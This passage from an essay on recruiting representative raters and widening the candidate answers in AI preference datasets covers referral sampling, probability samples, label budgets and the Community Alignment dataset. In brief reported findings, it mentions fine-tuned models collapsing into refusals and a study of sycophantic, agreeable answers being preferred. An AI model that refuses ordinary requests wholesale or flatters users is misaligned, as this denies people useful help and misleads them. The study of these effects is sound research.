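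The recruits also tended to resemble their recruiters. White recruiters brought in White people 85.5% of the time, and other recruiters did so 47.8% of the time, so λ for ethnicity was about 0.38. This is close to the value for p = 0.7 in the two-group model, where the seed's influence fades within a few waves. But people in the same chain were much more alike than would be expected from this λ. The correlation within chains was 0.66 for ethnicity and 0.86 for region, though both estimates are uncertain because there were few large chains. Clustering can evidently be strong even when λ is low, as Verdery and colleagues warned.

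The main lesson for a vendor is to limit the total number of people recruited through any one seed. Maslovskaya and colleagues limited invitations to five per person and chains to ten waves, but three chains still dominated the sample. Mercor's rules are looser, since one link can bring in 100 people in 30 days. A strict limit can also shrink the sample, however. If the researchers had capped each chain at 50 recruits, they would have had at most 332 people when the survey closed, although the slower chains might have grown with more time.

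### Referral randomised by the researcher

Even with random seeds, referrers can choose people like themselves at every later step. In *Randomized Recruitment Driven Sampling*, Visokay, Boudreau and colleagues (2026) instead have each participant list as many eligible contacts as possible, and the researcher picks at random whom to invite. This removes what Crawford and colleagues call preferential recruitment, but not homophily, because participants still list people they know.

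In the two-group model, picking recruits at random from people's contact lists helps only if people choose their own group more often than its share of their contacts. Suppose 70% of each person's contacts belong to their own group, but people choose someone from that group 90% of the time. Random selection lowers p from 0.9 to 0.7, and group A's expected share of the 63-person pool falls from 71% to 53%. If 90% of their contacts belong to their own group, random selection leaves p at 0.9.

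Visokay and colleagues first simulated a network of 10,000 people, 70% of them women, in which similar people tended to know each other. Both methods started from the same 76 seeds, mostly men under 22, and ran for 12 waves. The sample's average age and share of women approached the population's at a similar pace under both methods, slightly faster with random selection. The number of recruits differed more. Random selection recruited 1,908 people, compared with 900 when people referred the contacts most like themselves, because they more often named someone whom another participant had already named.

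The researchers ran the field test by phone with garment workers in Bangladesh during the COVID-19 pandemic. They paid participants 10 taka (about $0.12) for each colleague's number from their recent calls, up to ten numbers, whether or not the colleague later took part. In one arm, the researchers called the three colleagues the participant felt most comfortable referring. In the other, they called three at random. They then compared six characteristics of the men in each arm, such as age, marital status and schooling, with those in a 2017 survey of 1,500 workers.

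| Method of referral | Estimator | Error | 95% intervals containing the 2017 figure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferred contacts | Volz-Heckathorn | 3.71 | 0 of 6 |
| Random contacts | Volz-Heckathorn | 3.20 | 1 of 6 |
| Preferred contacts | Tree bootstrap | 3.12 | 4 of 6 |
| Random contacts | Tree bootstrap | 2.50 | 5 of 6 |

Random selection reduced the error by 14% with the first estimator and 20% with the second. It improved the uncertainty intervals much less. They improved mainly because the tree bootstrap, which resamples whole branches of the referral tree, made them wider. The comparison probably understates the benefit of random selection, since the researchers later began adding one randomly chosen contact to many of the preferred ones. The 2017 figures may also have been out of date.

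The results cover only men because the women's referral chains ended too early. Women make up most of the workforce, but they most often gave no contacts, according to *Randomized Respondent Driven Sampling* (Visokay, 2024), an earlier version of the study. Many women shared a phone with a husband or another male relative, and they had fewer chances to meet colleagues after work. Some feared getting colleagues into trouble. The researchers then followed up with every woman anyone named, but still had too few women for reliable estimates.

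A vendor could try the method quite easily. Mercor already lets people upload their LinkedIn contacts, so it could invite a random sample of those contacts instead of relying on referrers to choose whom to recommend. It would also have to stop paying only for successful recruits, because that gives referrers a reason to list the people most likely to pass. Paying for each name might encourage people to invent some, but this seems to have been rare in Bangladesh, where 4.7% of those who answered a call didn't know the name on the list. The vendor would be collecting details of people who never agreed to share them, and would still need another way to recruit from groups whose members have few contacts or don't want to name them.

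### Probability samples

To draw a probability sample, the researcher starts from a list that covers nearly everyone, such as postal addresses, and selects people from it at random instead of relying on referrals or volunteers. Raynes and Marlar (2026), of the polling company Gallup, explain that everyone then has a known chance of selection above zero, but that each completed survey costs more than one from an opt-in panel.

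People selected at random can still refuse to take part. Collins, of the survey company Survey 160, says that recruiting by post usually underrepresents groups including younger, Black and Hispanic adults, people without a degree and people on lower incomes. Enns and Marshall (2026) argue in *Probability-Based Samples Can No Longer Serve as the Heuristic* that researchers should stop treating random selection as a guarantee of accuracy. They work for a company that sells both random and non-random samples, but falling response rates support their point. Still, in the vaccine surveys, the small postal panel was far more accurate than the huge Facebook survey.

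Pew Research Center notes that finding enough members of a small group through random addresses can be very expensive, and that opt-in companies advertise that they can supply them cheaply. But the opt-in samples had especially large errors for young and Hispanic adults, whom postal recruitment also tends to miss. A developer may therefore need to recruit such groups separately and check how the recruits differ from the rest of their group.

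Rating is also a job that lasts weeks, and few people who agree to a short survey will want to take it. A probability sample is more practical as a benchmark than as a source of raters. If 200 randomly chosen adults each judged y and y′ once, the standard error would be 3.5 percentage points, less than half the eight-point error of the pool that is 70% A. These adults could also serve as the reference sample for propensity weights.

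### Where to spend the next 1,000 labels

Suppose a developer can afford 1,000 more labels. It already has one label from each of 700 members of A and 300 of B, weighted to match the population. As in the earlier example, the members of B in the pool prefer y with probability 0.5, while members of B in general prefer it with probability 0.3. To make the gap concrete, let half of B be people whom the present channels reach, and let the other half, whom they miss, prefer y with probability 0.1. The missing people are a quarter of the population, whose true share favouring y is

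0.5 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.50.

The developer could ask its present raters for a second label each, hire 1,000 new raters through the same channels, or recruit 1,000 people from the missing half of B. With a correlation of 0.05 between two labels from the same person, the results are:

| Source of the new labels | Expected estimate | Standard error (points) | Typical total error (points) |
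| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No new labels | 0.60 | 1.7 | 10.1 |
| Present raters | 0.60 | 1.2 | 10.1 |
| New raters of the same kind | 0.60 | 1.2 | 10.1 |
| The missing half of B | 0.50 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The first two options make the estimate more precise but leave it ten points too high. Recruiting the missing group improves precision just as much and also removes the bias.

Labels from the missing group will probably cost more. Rater pay varies widely. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset on how AI agents handle personal information, paid £10 an hour, while the vendor that supplied raters for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* set rates from $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. If raters make 30 comparisons an hour, 1,000 labels cost about $930 at the vendor's lowest rate. At its highest rate, the same money buys 311 labels. With 311 labels from the missing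 half of B, the total error is still 1.2 points, and with only 50 it is 1.5. The developer could therefore spend most of the budget on finding these people and still reduce the error substantially.

This result would also hold if the missing people's tastes were less different. Even at about three times the price per label, recruiting them gives a smaller total error than hiring more raters of the same kind if the missing people's probability of preferring y differs by more than about 2.4 percentage points from that of the members of B already in the pool. The developer won't know the difference in advance, but could detect one as large as 40 points from a first batch of 50 labels.

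Collecting more labels from the current raters makes sense for some purposes, such as measuring how consistently people answer, or when the task has a correct answer and those raters are good at it.

The calculation also assumes that the developer knows how large the missing group is. If the group is a fifth of the population instead of a quarter, the true share is 0.52 and the estimate of 0.50 is two points too low. This error is much smaller than the original ten points, but more labels won't reduce it. The developer would need a better count of the people its channels had missed, which it could get by asking a small probability sample how they look for work and whether they have ever come across this kind of job.

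## Widening the answers that raters compare

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* explains how a preference dataset can miss a disagreement completely, using the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular one about giving themselves time to heal. If the model writes only secular candidate answers, the raters' choices can't show who would have preferred a religious one.

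A representative pool doesn't solve this problem. In the two-group example, suppose the developer recruits 500 members of each group and each person judges one set of four answers, but only 15% of the sets include a religious reply. The other 850 labels contain no direct information about religious replies, however well the pool matches the population.

### How people's choices compare with models' answers

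To test how often this happens, researchers at Meta used the polling company YouGov to survey 3,000 adults in each of five countries: the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The samples were nationally representative by age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also by race. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a wedding toast or for help talking to their mother, and picked the best of four short answers to each.

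The answers differed mainly along two scales Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular-rational ones. The other goes from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as autonomy and tolerance. These scales covered 70% of the prompts, and the rest dealt with gender roles or individualism. For each prompt, Meta's Llama 3.3 model wrote answers from different perspectives. The researchers picked one for each end of a scale and a balanced one, and used Llama's default answer as the fourth.

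A secular-rational or self-expression choice scored 1, a balanced choice 0.5, and a traditional or survival choice 0. A person's score on each scale was the average of their choices. Scores differed little between countries and clustered around the middle in every one, but many people leaned clearly one way or the other.

The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts, and GPT-4o judged which side of the balanced answer each reply fell on. In English, nearly all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. The researchers call this an algorithmic monoculture, in which many different models produce the same kind of result. By their count, the models' English answers match only 41% of human preference scores. They got this figure by taking the lowest model score on each scale and counting the people who scored at least that high on both.

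The 41% figure probably exaggerates the mismatch, partly because it leaves out every choice of Llama's default answer, which Americans picked 61% of the time and Indians 35%. Including those choices moves people's scores towards self-expression, although many people still lean towards survival values.

Leaving them out also means that each person's score rests on very few choices. An American saw about 14 prompts on the two scales and picked a default answer to more than half of them, which leaves about three choices per scale. Someone who picked at random among the other three answers would have a 37% chance of scoring one-third or lower, so some of the variety in people's scores is due to chance. Chance affects a model's score much less because that score averages the model's answers to all the prompts.

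The judge's rules also pushed the models' scores towards the ends of the scales. A person who chose the balanced answer scored 0.5, but the judge almost always had to pick a side, so a model could score 1 for an answer that was only slightly more secular than the balanced one.

These problems affect the size of the gap, but they don't explain why so many models lean the same way. *Artificial Hivemind*, a separate 2025 study, also found that different models give similar answers to open-ended questions. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 newer models on 25 measures and found that they tend to say similar things in different words. Between 2024 and 2026, each model's answers became more repetitive on most of the measures that changed, while the models became less like one another. A developer who samples repeatedly from one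 model may therefore get less variety than before, and using several models may add more variety in wording than in content.

### Negatively correlated sampling

Developers usually generate candidate answers independently, by sampling several times from one model or once from each of several models. On average across the models, a set of four answers from one model to a survey prompt included an answer expressing traditional values 15% of the time and one expressing survival values 30% of the time. Raising the temperature didn't reliably help, because more random wording doesn't necessarily express different values.

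In negatively correlated sampling, including one kind of answer in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. The researchers did this with a short prompt that asked a model to write four replies at once, representing diverse values, with a marker before each so that the replies could be separated afterwards. The model writes each later reply with the earlier ones in its context, and the instruction steers it towards something different. Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values, although neither was mentioned in the prompt.

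Negative correlation alone can't explain most of that increase. If all prompts were equally likely to produce traditional answers, 15% coverage would mean that about 4% of individual answers were traditional, since 1 − 0.96⁴ = 0.15. Spreading these answers out so that no set contained two of them would raise coverage only to 4 × 4% = 16%. If some prompts produce traditional answers more often than others, the limit is higher, but it can't exceed 22%. Coverage of 60% requires at least 15% of all answers to be traditional, so the instruction must also have made the model write such answers more often.

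Wider sets make each label more useful. To get 600 sets that include a traditional answer, a developer would need about 4,000 sets under ordinary sampling but only 1,000 with the new prompt. Some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi than in English. The researchers suggest that translating such answers back might also widen the candidate sets, but they haven't tested this.

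### Training on the wider sets

The researchers next tested whether wider sets of answers change what a model learns. They took 5,463 opening prompts from PRISM for training and prepared three sets of candidate answers: ordinary samples from Llama 3.3, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated samples from Llama 3.3. For each of the four values, GPT-4o stood in for the raters and picked the answer that best expressed that value.

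They adapted Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters to these choices, using four methods. One put ten examples of preferred answers in the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate the preferred answers. The other two methods, DPO and a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, started from the fine-tuned model. GPT-4o then compared each adapted model with the original on 608 new prompts. The table shows how often the smaller model beat the original after DPO, where 50% means no change.

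| Value to learn | Ordinary samples, one model | PRISM's 21 models | Negatively correlated samples, one model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

The models learned something about traditional and survival values from PRISM's answers, but much less than from the wider sets. Negatively correlated samples gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of four methods, two model sizes and four values. The exception was prompting the smaller model towards survival values, where the win rate was 43% with negatively correlated samples and 49% with PRISM's answers.

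Preference models learn so little from ordinary sets of answers because the answers often don't differ in the relevant value. The judge then sees a tie, the researchers pick a winner arbitrarily, and the preference model learns from noise. Drawing answers from 21 models can also introduce an irrelevant clue. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) found in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* that reward models trained on PRISM relied heavily on which model had written an answer. Taking all the answers from one model removes that clue.

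The GRPO comparison is less well controlled than the DPO one, where every result in the table used the same penalty strength (β), 0.05. For survival values under GRPO, the researchers set β at 0.1 or 0.05 for the wider datasets but at 0.4 for both ordinary ones, because models trained on ordinary data tended to collapse into refusals when the penalty was weaker. The stronger penalty may explain some of the difference.

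GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and scored the trained models. The researchers argue that this is fair because they were testing whether a model could learn the judge's preferences, and every dataset had the same judge. But some of the more varied answers may have made their values too obvious. In one published example, a model trained towards secular-rational values calls itself "a critical thinker", a phrase that a judge could easily reward. When the researchers later collected answers for human raters, they told Llama not to begin with phrases that announced a perspective.

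The judge also had a consistent preference, whereas real populations are often divided. If a population is evenly split between y and y′, an accurate reward model assigns the two replies equal rewards, and the optimal policy produces y no more often than the starting model did. Fine-tuning first on people's preferred answers, as the researchers did before DPO and GRPO, could make the starting model produce y more often.

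### The Community Alignment dataset

The researchers then used negatively correlated sampling to build the Community Alignment dataset. In it, 3,603 raters from the same five countries made 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English. At the start of each conversation, raters chose among three varied answers and one default answer from Llama 3.3. In later turns, they chose among four varied answers. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can see how people's opinions of the same answers differ.

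The researchers wanted the raters in each country to match its generative AI users, rather than all its adults, in age, gender, ethnicity and education. Their vendor had trouble finding such a pool. People over 55 struggled with the software and often needed help by video call, and 69% of the Indian raters were men. The researchers recruited in spring 2025 and again that autumn, the second time to reach underrepresented groups. They then used Flanigan and colleagues' panel-selection algorithm to pick 2,215 people, keeping each age, gender and ethnic group's share within ten percentage points of its target in every country.

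The researchers couldn't balance education. Only 8% of the American raters had stopped at secondary school or earlier, and this rose to just 9% in the balanced group. Every rater also needed some English, even to judge answers in Hindi or Portuguese, because the instructions were in English and the vendor checked written explanations in English.

A varied set of answers doesn't make up for gaps in the pool of raters. When Verhoeven and colleagues trained reward models on the balanced English part of the dataset, the models were much worse at predicting the choices of unfamiliar raters with at most a secondary education. These raters' English was as good as other raters' and they discussed similar topics, so neither explains the difference. But nearly all of them had joined in the second round, so the cause could be education itself or something else about the people recruited then.

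### What the chosen contrasts may distort

The dataset's prompt asks only for "diverse values", but the evidence that the method works comes from two scales chosen in advance. The researchers had some evidence for choosing these scales, which stood out in their earlier study, where about 200 people in each country judged sets of answers and wrote their own when none was suitable. They acknowledge that the scales don't cover every kind of disagreement, and that their evidence of a gap in ordinary datasets is stronger than their evidence that negatively correlated sampling closes it.

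Answers can vary in the values they express and still be very similar in other ways. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to score how strongly answers agreed with users' claims. Both answers were equally agreeable in 70% of the pairs compared from Community Alignment, 52% from Chatbot Arena and 40% from Anthropic's early dataset. When the answers differed in agreeableness, raters chose the more agreeable one about 52% of the time in Community Alignment and 59% in the other two. The lower rate in Community Alignment may be good news about sycophancy, but the datasets also differ in their raters, prompts and instructions, so the sampling method may not be the reason.

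Contrasting answers may also exaggerate disagreement. For the survey, the researchers deliberately picked sets whose answers were clearly distinct. Someone who rarely thinks about religion when asking for travel advice may notice it when one of four answers mentions a pilgrimage. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* uses the term "constructed preference" for a choice that people put together on the spot from whatever stands out, and recommends interpreting it with caution. A developer could show the same raters a milder version of the contrast a week later. If many switch sides, the original set probably overstated how much they cared.

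Even when every preference is genuine, a reward model's ranking depends on which answers raters compare. A developer should therefore include ordinary answers alongside the contrasting ones, as Community Alignment does in the first turn, and record how it generated each answer.

### Checking coverage before paying raters

A developer can check the candidate answers cheaply before hiring a full pool of raters. It should first find out what people want, since a model asked for diverse answers may omit a view that many people hold or invent one that hardly anyone holds. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that generating many different answers doesn't guarantee coverage of the positions people support. The developer could ask a small sample of the target population to answer a few dozen typical prompts with the replies they would like to receive.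 The sample should include extra people from small groups, whose views a random sample could easily miss.

The developer can then compare those replies with the candidates. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) describes a method that splits people's answers into separate claims and checks how many of them a model covers, so no one has to choose value categories in advance. It also reports that models covered fewer views once a user had revealed a belief, so the developer should check such prompts separately.

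The comparison should cover positions as well as topics. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compared book reviews by people and by language models. When asked to write as different personas, Gemini 2.5 covered 98% of the topics that people raised, but all the models covered far fewer of people's perspectives on those topics. For the grief prompt, every answer in a set could mention religion without any of them offering religious comfort.

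Software can do some of this work. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, 2025) introduced an automated measure of how well models represent a range of views, and its rankings correlated at 0.88 with human judgements. The measure is therefore useful for choosing a model to write the candidates, but people should still check a sample of the sets. Another common shortcut converts each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how close the lists are. Qiu and colleagues found that this score correlated at only 0.42 with people's judgements of whether two answers meant the same thing, compared with 0.61 for a method that matched individual sentences.

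The developer can then use a sample of prompts to measure coverage, the share of answer sets that include a given view. If 30 of 200 sets include a religious reply, coverage is 15%, with a 95% margin of error of about five percentage points. If that is too low, the developer can change the instruction, ask for the missing view directly or have people write some of the answers.

A short pilot with raters from every group can show what these checks missed, as long as raters can reject all four answers and describe what they wanted instead. If members of B do this much more often than members of A, the answers probably leave out something that B wants, and hiring more members of B won't help until the answers change.
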